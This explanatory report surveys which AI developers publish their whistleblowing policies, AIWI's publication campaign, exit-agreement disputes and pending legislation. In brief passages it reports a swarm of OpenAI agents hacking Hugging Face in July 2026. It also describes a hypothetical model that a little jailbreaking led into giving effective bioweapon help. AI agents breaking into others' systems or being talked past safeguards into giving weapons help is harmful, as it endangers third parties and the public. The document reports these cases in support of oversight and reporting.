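# AI companies' whistleblowing policies: which are public, and how outsiders assess them

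## What is an AI company's whistleblowing policy, and why would outsiders want to read it?

A whistleblowing policy is a company's written rules on who may report wrongdoing or danger, to whom, and with what protection. Companies in many industries have one, typically to deal with fraud, bribery and harassment. At a company that develops advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, the same rules may also have to cover an engineer's concern that a new model is unsafe. OpenAI has published the full text of its policy, which it calls a Raising Concerns Policy. Anthropic has published part of its rules, and campaigners want the other developers to publish theirs.

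Internal reporting keeps a matter inside the company. An employee tells a manager, a hotline or the compliance team (the staff who check that the company obeys the law and its own rules). External reporting takes the matter to a regulator or another public authority and, more rarely, to the public. People who report externally have usually tried internally first, so a warning tends to reach the internal channel first, and the company can lose it there. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites evidence of this on its campaign page, *AI Companies*. According to a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, which pays awards for useful tips, three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem within their organisation. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist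 who covered the Snowden leaks writes that almost all of their sources had tried an official channel and failed. Both samples include only people who eventually went outside, so neither can show how often an internal report puts things right.

### What only insiders see

Much of the evidence about a model's dangers stays inside the company that built it. The company's employees monitor training, run safety tests and attend the meeting that decides on a launch, and the company chooses which test results to publish. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, describes a hypothetical test in which a model, after a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company launches the model anyway. It may have broken no law, and an employee who worked on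 the test may be the government's best chance of learning of the result.

Real cases are less dramatic but follow the same pattern. US legislators Warren and Trahan wrote in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee reported the test and the press covered it.

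In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary that AIWI's founder wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The commentary is advocacy, and its examples only partly support its case, since outsiders discovered both incidents without a whistleblower. But they did so after the agents had reached somebody else's computers, whereas a bad test result that a company files away has no victim who might notice it.

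Several developers have also published safety frameworks, which are their own rules for handling severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can read these commitments but can rarely see whether the companies keep them. Transformer's writer thinks whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public to find out.

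### What a reader should find in the policy

A whistleblowing policy needs to specify whom it covers, what they may report, who receives the report, how anonymity works, what happens next and by when, what counts as retaliation, and which outside routes stay open. The 12 January 2026 version of OpenAI's policy covers all of these (OpenAI, 2026), so most of the examples can come from it.

A policy's personal scope is the group of people it covers or protects. OpenAI's policy includes employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. Broad scope matters because contractors and outside testers also see unreleased models, and someone the policy leaves out may know as much as an employee but has no promise from the company to rely on. AIWI reads Anthropic's published rules as open to research partners and evaluation organisations, although Anthropic wrote them for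 its employees and board members.

A policy's material scope is the kinds of concern it covers. OpenAI has one category for misconduct, covering breaches of law or company policy and health and safety risks at work, and another for "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Employees can use the second category to report that OpenAI has failed to comply with its own Preparedness Framework. LawAI's imaginary tester would have nothing to report under a policy that left out dangers that break no rule. Anthropic's published document is much narrower, covering suspected breaches of the RSP. AIWI notes that Anthropic leaves other misconduct to policies it had not made public.

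A whistleblowing policy specifies who receives reports, and some recipients may have a reason to bury them. OpenAI's staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal team or a hotline called the Integrity Line. Transformer's writer objected that OpenAI's earlier policy routed reports through the legal team, which would also have to represent the company in any dispute. In its current policy, OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report to an investigator.

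A company that receives a confidential report knows who made it and limits who else finds out, but it never learns the name behind an anonymous one. OpenAI (2026) dates its Integrity Line to April 2024 in the announcement that accompanies its policy. The company can send questions back through the line without learning who the reporter is, and it states that it cannot access the technical data that might identify them. No software can stop the contents of a report from giving clues to who sent it, since a report about an experiment run by four people narrows the possible senders to those four.

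A person who reports a concern can use a policy's deadlines to judge whether the company is late in responding. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. In some kinds of cases, it may also contact the person 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. OpenAI reviews AI safety concerns separately and sets no such deadlines for that review.

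Retaliation is harm done to a person because they reported. OpenAI's definition ranges from dismissal and demotion to "a pattern of intentionally isolating you", but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is reasonable, but most disputes will start there, because a poor appraisal looks the same on paper whether it reflects bad work or retaliation. One insider who answered an anonymous AIWI survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The reason for a dismissal can be just as hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and almost nobody can prove which account is true.

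OpenAI tells its staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority and need not warn the company first. It names the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, among others. The list does not include newspapers, and an appendix for the European Union says that the law there protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. OpenAI also still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. There is a fair argument for some limit of this kind, because, as LawAI points out, a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring someone with access to them. It might also protect people who publish details that help others copy a dangerous capability.

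### When the contract contradicts the policy

A contract can stop employees from raising concerns in ways that a company's whistleblowing policy allows. A non-disparagement agreement forbids current or former employees to criticise the company, whereas a nondisclosure agreement protects confidential information. LawAI explains that the terms OpenAI presented to departing staff until 2024 would have barred them from criticising the company for life, even on the basis of public facts. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI, which was reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers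 slam company on safety*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and said that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The same kind of clause surfaced at Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2026. After a former colleague spoke to the BBC, staff in London checked their contracts and found that they could never criticise the company, even after leaving, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. Google replied that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave and had removed the post-employment part for new hires. Existing contracts stay as they are, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

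British law already voids any such term to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, which is broadly a public-interest report of a crime, a legal breach or a danger to health and safety. One employee concluded that if Google cannot enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate. Whatever Google intended, an unenforceable clause can still silence someone who does not want to test it in court. Anyone assessing a whistleblowing policy therefore also needs to know what the employment contract contains.

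### Existing, public, good, working

Four claims about a company are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence: that it has a whistleblowing policy, that the policy is public, that its text is good, and that the system works in practice.

Outsiders usually have only the company's word that a policy exists. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI answered that it had a policy and kept it private because it "Only applies to xAI employees". If xAI answered truthfully, a document exists, but nobody outside the company can say more about it. AIWI classes disclosing only that a policy exists as Level 0.

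To establish whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, a reader has to check that the published document is the full policy and the current version. Anthropic's published document is not its full policy. OpenAI replaced its 2024 policy with a 13-page revision after AIWI had fully evaluated the old text, and a verdict on the old wording does not carry over to the new. AIWI calls publication of the full policy "policy transparency", or Level 1.

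Judging whether a policy is good requires comparing its text with a standard. AIWI points to International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) guidelines, an ISO standard for internal whistleblowing systems, and principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. AIWI warns that a company with a weak policy can still do well in AIWI's own transparency ratings, because they don't measure policy quality.

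Evidence that a whistleblowing system works has to come from its use: how many reports arrived and what came of them, how many of the people who reported have since left, whether staff trust the channel, and what an independent auditor found. AIWI calls publishing this evidence "effectiveness transparency", or Level 2. A dispute at OpenAI shows why a policy's wording is no substitute. In early October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replies that they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. Its Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation but also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so both accounts are consistent with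 the policy. Only facts about what the three did, and about how OpenAI has treated colleagues who did the same, could show which account is right.

Outsiders cannot check whether a company's rules protect whistleblowers unless the company publishes them. AIWI describes transparency as necessary but not sufficient for robust protection. Calling it necessary goes slightly too far, because a company could treat its whistleblowers well under rules that no outsider has seen.

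### Who reads it, and for what

Employees who are wondering whether to report have the most to lose. They want to know whether the policy covers them and their concern, and whether they can stay anonymous. They should be able to find this on the company's internal network, but a public copy lets them read the policy at home, or show it to a lawyer, without anyone at work knowing. AIWI's case for publication rests on interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies, a large share of whom did not know or understand their employer's system. One insider wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly"; another claimed that the company automatically told managers which employees had taken its training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI is a campaigning group that gathered this testimony itself, and "a large share" is not a precise figure.

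A public policy lets job candidates compare employers while they still have some bargaining power. The DeepMind staff who went back in October 2026 to check their contracts for a lifetime ban on criticism had signed them long before. Regulators and legislators can see what a company's policy leaves unprotected and decide whether the law should cover it. Investors take an interest too. According to AIWI, Trillium Asset Management has called on Google to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed.

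Outside assessors, such as AIWI and the Future of Life Institute, read whistleblowing policies to judge them and compare companies. They can criticise a policy's wording only if they have the text, so a company that publishes a mediocre policy can draw more complaints than a rival whose only visible fault is not publishing one. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, since a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets. Publication may still embarrass a company, and AIWI is counting on that pressure to improve the policies over time.

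## Who has campaigned for publication, and what have they asked for?

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first large AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, after five months of trouble over the contracts it gave to departing staff. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign to get the other developers to publish theirs.

### From exit agreements to a published policy

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes the central passage on his blog. The agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

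Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, and said he had not known about it but should have. Vox then obtained internal documents that, according to Gizmodo, showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity threat. The signatures cast doubt on his claim that he did not know, but do not disprove it, because executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely.

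On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It released them from their non-disparagement terms unless the terms were mutual, and said it would remove the language from its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised.

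The "right to warn" letter followed on 4 June. Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. The six anonymous ones all came from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* they called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish critics through their vested benefits.
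- It will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism by current and former staff, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted a limit on the last principle. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public.

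OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. OpenAI dates the hotline to April 2024, before the Vox report, so it cannot have been a response to that report. The signers wanted more than a hotline. They asked for verifiable anonymity and a reporting route outside the company.

Anonymous whistleblowers had already submitted a separate complaint to the SEC in June, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. On 1 July, a letter on their behalf urged the SEC's chair to enforce the agency's rules against nondisclosure agreements that discourage people from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The press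 published the story on 13 July.

The open letter's signers had complained of gaps in the law, but the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC said OpenAI's contracts broke existing law. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, argued that the contracts blocked employees from raising concerns with federal regulators. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

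Senator Chuck Grassley, who had passed the whistleblowers' letter to the press, then wrote his own letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation, all by 15 August.

Neither Grassley nor the signers of the open letter had asked OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy, but OpenAI did so in October 2024. The posted three-page copy is marked "v.10.2024", and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives the same month. AIWI attributes the publication to public pressure over the non-disparagement terms. The timing is consistent with that, though the only reason OpenAI gives for the policy is its belief in rigorous debate about AI.

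In the 2024 text, OpenAI promised not to retaliate and left staff free to report to the SEC or any other agency that enforces the law. On paper, this addressed the main point of the SEC complaint. The open letter's fourth principle asked for protection for people who take confidential warnings to the public, but the text made no such promise.

### The campaign of July 2025

AIWI launched "Publish Your Policies" on 30 July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. Two former technology entrepreneurs, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, lead AIWI, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German organisation that supports whistleblowers, hosts it. The campaign addressed six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Only OpenAI had already published its policy at the launch, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish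 Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025).

In its launch post, AIWI named 33 supporters, 14 from the whistleblowing field and 19 from AI. The first group includes Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center. The second includes the Future of Life Institute, the youth-led advocacy group Encode, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had also endorsed the 2024 letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. No AI company is on the list. By January 2026, AIWI counted "35+" signatories.

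Some of the campaign's supporters also assess the policies. The Future of Life Institute grades them in its AI Safety Index, and Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who signed the call, later helped AIWI evaluate OpenAI's policy. The campaign, the index and the evaluation are therefore not three independent opinions, even when they agree.

AIWI asked for less than the signers of the 2024 letter, who had wanted companies to give up certain contract terms and tolerate public criticism. AIWI first demanded only that companies publish their existing whistleblowing policies, and outsiders can check in a minute whether a company has done so. It expected better policies to follow once lawyers, scholars and employees could point to the weak ones.

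### Levels 0, 1 and 2

On its campaign page, AIWI sorts companies by how much they disclose. A company at Level 0 has published a basic statement such as "we have a whistleblowing policy", a generic promise not to retaliate, and an email address or hotline. AIWI found that all six companies had disclosed at least this much. It calls Level 0 insufficient because it gives outsiders nothing substantive to evaluate.

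For Level 1, policy transparency, AIWI lists what a company should make public:

- the policy itself, in several versions if the rules differ between countries;
- a statement from senior leaders that the policy is active and maintained, and that following it is essential to the company's culture;
- a statement that the policy creates individually enforceable rights, and for whom;
- the people and the kinds of wrongdoing that the policy covers, along with most of the underlying documents, such as a Responsible Scaling Policy;
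- the reporting channels and investigation procedures, including deadlines, appeals and the departments responsible;
- the guarantees of independence;
- the measures that protect and support people who report;
- the outside authorities to whom they may report, and any right to go public.

AIWI considers this insufficient too, since a hostile culture or leadership can get around even a strong policy.

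Level 2, effectiveness transparency, calls for evidence of how the system performs. AIWI's examples are:

- the number of reports that the company received and resolved;
- summaries of the outcomes and of what the company put right;
- complaints of retaliation, and what became of the people who reported, such as the percentage who "left";
- how satisfied those people were, and how often they appealed;
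- the share of anonymous reports over time;
- evidence, for instance from anonymous surveys, that staff know, understand and trust the system;
- evidence of regular reviews and of the resulting improvements, ideally from a recurring external audit.

AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good. It argues that companies that take whistleblowing seriously should be collecting this evidence anyway, so they would only have to publish it. It also offers them free help finding auditors. AIWI demands at least Level 1 and sets Level 2 as the goal for every company.

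AIWI's ratings are not supposed to depend on a policy's quality, but some items on its Level 1 list do. A company whose policy lacks enforceable rights, appeals or guarantees of independence would have to add them before it could truthfully publish a statement that the policy provides them.

AIWI calls the items examples and has not insisted on all of them. It credits OpenAI with Level 1, although AIWI's evaluation found that the company's 2024 policy left feedback to the company's discretion and did not make clear whether staff could enforce the policy's promises. In practice, a company seems to reach Level 1 by publishing its full policy, whatever the policy contains.

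### How good are the arguments?

AIWI's claim that no trade secrets are at stake is sound for Level 1. OpenAI has published two versions of its policy, and both consist of reporting routes, definitions and promises that would not help a competitor build a model.

The companies' own explanations do not rely on trade secrets either. In the Future of Life Institute's summer survey, xAI said its policy was not public because it applies only to xAI's own employees. That reason would justify hiding almost any staff policy, including those that other companies publish. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked again later that year, xAI again reported a non-public policy but gave no reason. Anthropic also reported a non-public policy, but expected "to share more publicly in the near future", and it has since published part of its rules. Google DeepMind described its policy as public and linked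 to Google's code of conduct in support. It also mentioned "several internal policies" but did not link to them.

A better objection to publication is that employees can hold a company to a public promise more easily than to a private one, and AIWI wants them to be able to do so in court. A company's lawyers could raise this objection, but no company gave it as a reason in the survey.

Level 2 poses a greater confidentiality risk. A summary of how a company handled a warning about an unreleased model might reveal something about the model and, if the team is small, might also identify whoever raised it. Company-wide totals would avoid most of that risk.

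AIWI also argues that companies in other industries already publish. It names Tata Steel, Heineken, the bank ABN Amro and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases, an item on the Level 2 list, mostly in annual reports.

However, most of the evidence comes from the Netherlands, where European Union law already requires larger employers to run internal reporting channels, while five of the six companies in the campaign are American or have American parents. ASML is a fair example of a technology company that publishes its policy, but it supplies the AI industry and does not develop frontier models. Its policy may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI developer should write about dangerous capabilities. AIWI's other examples include Volkswagen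 and Apple, which, like OpenAI, published their policies only after misconduct or public pressure.

The third argument is that publication invites correction, and OpenAI's policy is the only real test of this so far. AIWI and a group of experts evaluated the 2024 policy, sent their findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one, which at least partly met most of AIWI's recommendations, according to AIWI's preliminary reading. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before it received the evaluation. The new policy also refers to California's SB 53, so the company may have been responding to the law. Publication made detailed criticism possible, but it is much less certain that the criticism changed the policy.

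AIWI also says that better whistleblowing systems are good for companies. It cites, among other sources, a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms, which found that firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This correlation doesn't show that reporting was the cause, because firms that encourage reports may be better run in other ways. The study also looked at the use of internal channels, which employees can use heavily even when the company hasn't published its policy.

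AIWI's example of investor support, Trillium Asset Management's request to Google, has a similar limit. Trillium was concerned about how well Google's system worked, and AIWI describes the request as one for a review, not for publication. Trillium's chief advocacy officer, Jonas Kron, argued that "Whistleblowers protect investors, not management". The Verge covered the request in April 2021, more than four years before the campaign.

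One objection to publication is that a well-written public policy could encourage people to use a channel that will not protect them. The National Whistleblower Center signed the call, yet it generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially when the company's lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must serve the company. AIWI recognizes this danger and tells insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious.

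In the same advice, AIWI cites research on retaliation cases brought against companies under federal law. More than nine in ten of the whistleblowers in those cases had reported internally. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, because most whistleblowers report internally first and would make up most of the retaliation cases even if both routes carried the same risk. The objection still has some merit, and it is a reason to want Level 2 evidence as well as the policy's text.

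### How the companies responded

AIWI lobbied the companies privately as well as publicly, and some were supportive, according to Transformer. During the 2025 campaign, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. The outlet did not name the company, and the letter's legal grounds are unknown, so it can't be counted against any particular developer. It does show that at least one company treated a request to publish its whistleblowing policy as a legal matter.

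The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That argument is stronger against a law than against publishing a policy. An employee who makes a protected disclosure might reveal technical details, and legislators have to decide who may receive them, but publishing a hotline's address reveals no technical details. A company can therefore oppose a broad whistleblower law and publish its own policy without contradicting itself, as OpenAI has.

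Competition may also push AI companies to publish their policies. The Information presented OpenAI's January 2026 policy revision as going further than Anthropic, which had taken similar steps, and suggested that it could put pressure on other AI companies.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Koch began to focus his public arguments on the law. On 20 August, Sayidali and colleagues, including Koch, urged Congress to expand current proposals to protect AI whistleblowers. In October, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Koch and his co-authors argued that the firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies police themselves.

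New York's attorney general, Letitia James, also issued an alert encouraging people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints directly with her office through its secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

In Congress, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its supporters include the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the Center for AI Policy, all of which also signed AIWI's call. The bill would legally protect current and former employees and independent contractors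 of AI companies from retaliation, even if their company has never published a policy.

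## Which companies have published their policies, and how much of them?

By summer 2026, OpenAI was the only large AI developer to have published a whistleblowing policy that covers both ordinary misconduct and dangers from AI. Anthropic had published its rules for one kind of report and kept the rest internal. Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba had public codes of conduct with passages on reporting, while xAI and Mistral had published little more than a claim that protections exist. The Future of Life Institute looked for policies at nine developers for its 2026 AI Safety Index and found nothing from two of them, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

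| Company | Public document, summer 2026 | What it covers | What outsiders cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy (October 2024, revised 12 January 2026) | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Some staff rules that the policy mentions without a link |
| Anthropic | RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy (December 2025, updated early 2026) | Suspected breaches of the RSP | The general whistleblowing policy |
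| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Reporting routes and a ban on retaliation | "Several internal policies" on whistleblowing |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Reporting routes, investigations and a ban on retaliation | Whistleblower and Complaint Policy; planned rules on AI risks |
| xAI | A statement only | Reports to government agencies about imminent threats | The whole policy |
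| Mistral | A statement only | An anonymous channel for "potential issues or fraud concerns" | The whole policy |
| Alibaba | Code of Ethics | Breaches of law, the code and group policies | Whistleblower rules and procedures |
| Z.ai | None found | – | Whether a policy exists |
| DeepSeek | None found | – | Whether a policy exists |

### OpenAI's full policy and Anthropic's partial one

OpenAI seems to have published the document its own staff use. Both its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) and the longer version that replaced it contain shortcuts such as "go/HRBP", which normally work only on a company's internal network.

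OpenAI's current policy still depends on other documents. It asks staff to report conduct that might violate the company's Behavior Spec, Employee Handbooks or other policies, but doesn't link to the Behavior Spec or the handbooks. It does link to a separate code for suppliers. The policy makes up for much of this by listing twelve categories of misconduct, nearly all with examples. The missing detail matters most for the category that covers intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on developing, testing and using AI safely, because the document doesn't list those policies.

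In the Future of Life Institute's survey of late 2025, Anthropic answered that its policy was not public and referred readers to its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety commitments. Within weeks, in December, it published its rules on reporting breaches of the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), dated 18 December, called Anthropic the first major AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, since AIWI had been campaigning for nearly five months and California had enacted SB 53, which includes whistleblower provisions, in September.

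Anthropic released an updated version of its whistleblowing policy to staff in February 2026 and has since made it public. According to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, the update adds reporting channels, lets employees ask informally about a possible breach, and follows version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic describes its policy as public, but in the same answer mentions a separate internal policy for breaches of the law, company rules and its own standards. The institute dates the latest public version to February 2026 in one place and 24 March in another, so it is worth checking the version before quoting the document.

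Anthropic's Transparency Hub covers more, but in much less detail. It lists three ways for employees to report safety concerns: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the RSP. The published policy covers reports of RSP breaches, such as skipping a test the RSP requires. An employee who suspects accounting fraud has to look for the rules on the company's network.

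AIWI's ratings table, in a copy of its campaign page from 26 June 2026, still had "No" for Anthropic under Level 1, which covers published policies, and "Yes" only for OpenAI. Yet in December AIWI had written that four of the six companies in its campaign did not publish their policies, which leaves Anthropic and OpenAI as the two that did. AIWI may have decided that a partial policy doesn't qualify. More probably it has not updated the page, which still describes OpenAI as the only exception and cites an older edition of the AI Safety Index as evidence that Anthropic had published nothing. Until AIWI corrects or explains the entry, the table is not a reliable source for Anthropic's status.

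### Codes of conduct at Google, Meta and Alibaba

Google covers whistleblowing in its code of conduct, a general set of rules for staff that also covers many other subjects. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code sets out where employees can take different concerns and what they can report, and it forbids retaliation. These rules also apply to the extended workforce, such as contractors. Nothing in the summary is specific to AI.

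In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 survey, Google said its rules explicitly cover breaches of its AI safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements about AI to regulators or the public. It also chose the survey's most generous option for deadlines, under which it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and reach a final outcome within 90. If Google missed a deadline, the person who made the report could take the matter to the company's leadership or to a regulator. OpenAI, which had not yet revised its policy, and xAI both said they had no specific timelines.

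Google's stated deadlines were the best of the three. But the institute's summary of the code includes no deadlines, so they presumably appear in Google's internal policies, where outsiders cannot check the wording or any exceptions. Google reported no changes in 2026.

In the same survey, Google disclosed that its agreements with staff contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses. It said these limited only public disclosure and left people free to report internally or to regulators. The form had no question about which of the two types of clause a company used. DeepMind's London staff could have found only a hint here of the lifetime ban on criticism that they discovered in their contracts about a year later.

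Meta gave no answers on whistleblowing in either of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 surveys. In December 2025, Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they would be willing to publish their policies, and neither responded. In 2026, Meta told the institute that it has a non-public Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which is available to all its personnel and summarised in its public code of conduct. The institute found that the code names this policy but does not link to it. Outsiders can read the code's account of reporting channels, investigations and the ban on retaliation. They can also read a separate harassment policy and open the web page of Meta's reporting line.

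Meta is also writing rules for reporting AI risks. They will cover breaches of its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in SB 53. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta also answered that its existing whistleblowing policy explicitly covers breaches of the framework. Both answers can be true if the existing policy covers such breaches in general terms and the new rules will add a dedicated route. Outsiders can't see the existing policy, so they can't tell what employees could have relied on while Meta was still drafting the new rules.

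Alibaba's Code of Ethics is less informative. Under the code, staff should report breaches of the law, the code or related group policies to a Compliance Officer, and Alibaba promises that they will not suffer retaliation. The code also refers to whistleblower rules and procedures that the company may update, but the institute found no public copy of them. The institute cites the version that Alibaba filed with the SEC in 2014, years before the company released its first Qwen language model, so Alibaba almost certainly didn't write it with dangerous AI capabilities in mind.

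### xAI, Mistral and the companies that disclose nothing

xAI has stated publicly that its employees have "whistleblower protections enabling them to raise concerns to relevant government agencies" about imminent threats to public safety. Everything else that outsiders know about its policy comes from two sets of survey answers, and these don't match.

In summer 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its human resources department oversaw whistleblowing, that management had to approve an investigation before it began, and that the policy did not provide for anonymous reports. A few months later, it told the institute that its compliance or legal department was in charge, that investigations could start without approval, and that people could report anonymously.

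Those changes would all help whistleblowers, but others would leave them less protected. In the summer, xAI answered that its policy covered credible safety concerns even when no rule was broken, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading claims about what its AI can do. By the end of the year, it selected only breaches of law and regulation. It had also selected five kinds of retaliation that its policy explicitly prohibits, including dismissal and blacklisting, but later changed its answer to "None of the above".

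xAI may have rewritten its policy between the two surveys, or a different employee may have filled in the form. Anyone with both versions of the text could settle the question in a few minutes. The later answers may now be out of date as well, because SpaceX confirmed in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, and xAI did not answer the whistleblowing questions in that year's survey.

Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for "users" to report problems or suspected fraud. The Future of Life Institute found this statement on Mistral's trust page, which describes the company's security and compliance measures, but did not find the policy itself. It is unclear whether "users" means staff, customers or both, and the statement does not mention dangerous models.

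Z.ai, listed in the first survey under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, chose "Prefer not to answer" in both 2025 surveys. In 2026 it selected "No changes since last year", which again let it skip the section. DeepSeek didn't answer the whistleblowing questions in any of the three surveys. Either company may have internal rules it has never mentioned in public. The institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety, so Chinese developers may face less legal pressure to write such rules.

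Neither the index nor AIWI's campaign covers Microsoft or Amazon, although both develop AI models. The institute does cite Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are very open about their internal whistleblowing systems and publish annual statistics on them. In its June 2026 table, AIWI credited none of the six AI companies it covered with publishing anything comparable.

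### When is a policy public?

Google and Meta each have a public code of conduct and keep their detailed whistleblowing rules internal. Yet Google told the institute that its policy was public, while Meta said that its policy was not. This is partly because companies had to choose a single answer on the form about whether they had a whistleblowing policy and whether people could read it without login credentials. A company with one public document and several internal ones had to decide which of them was "the policy".

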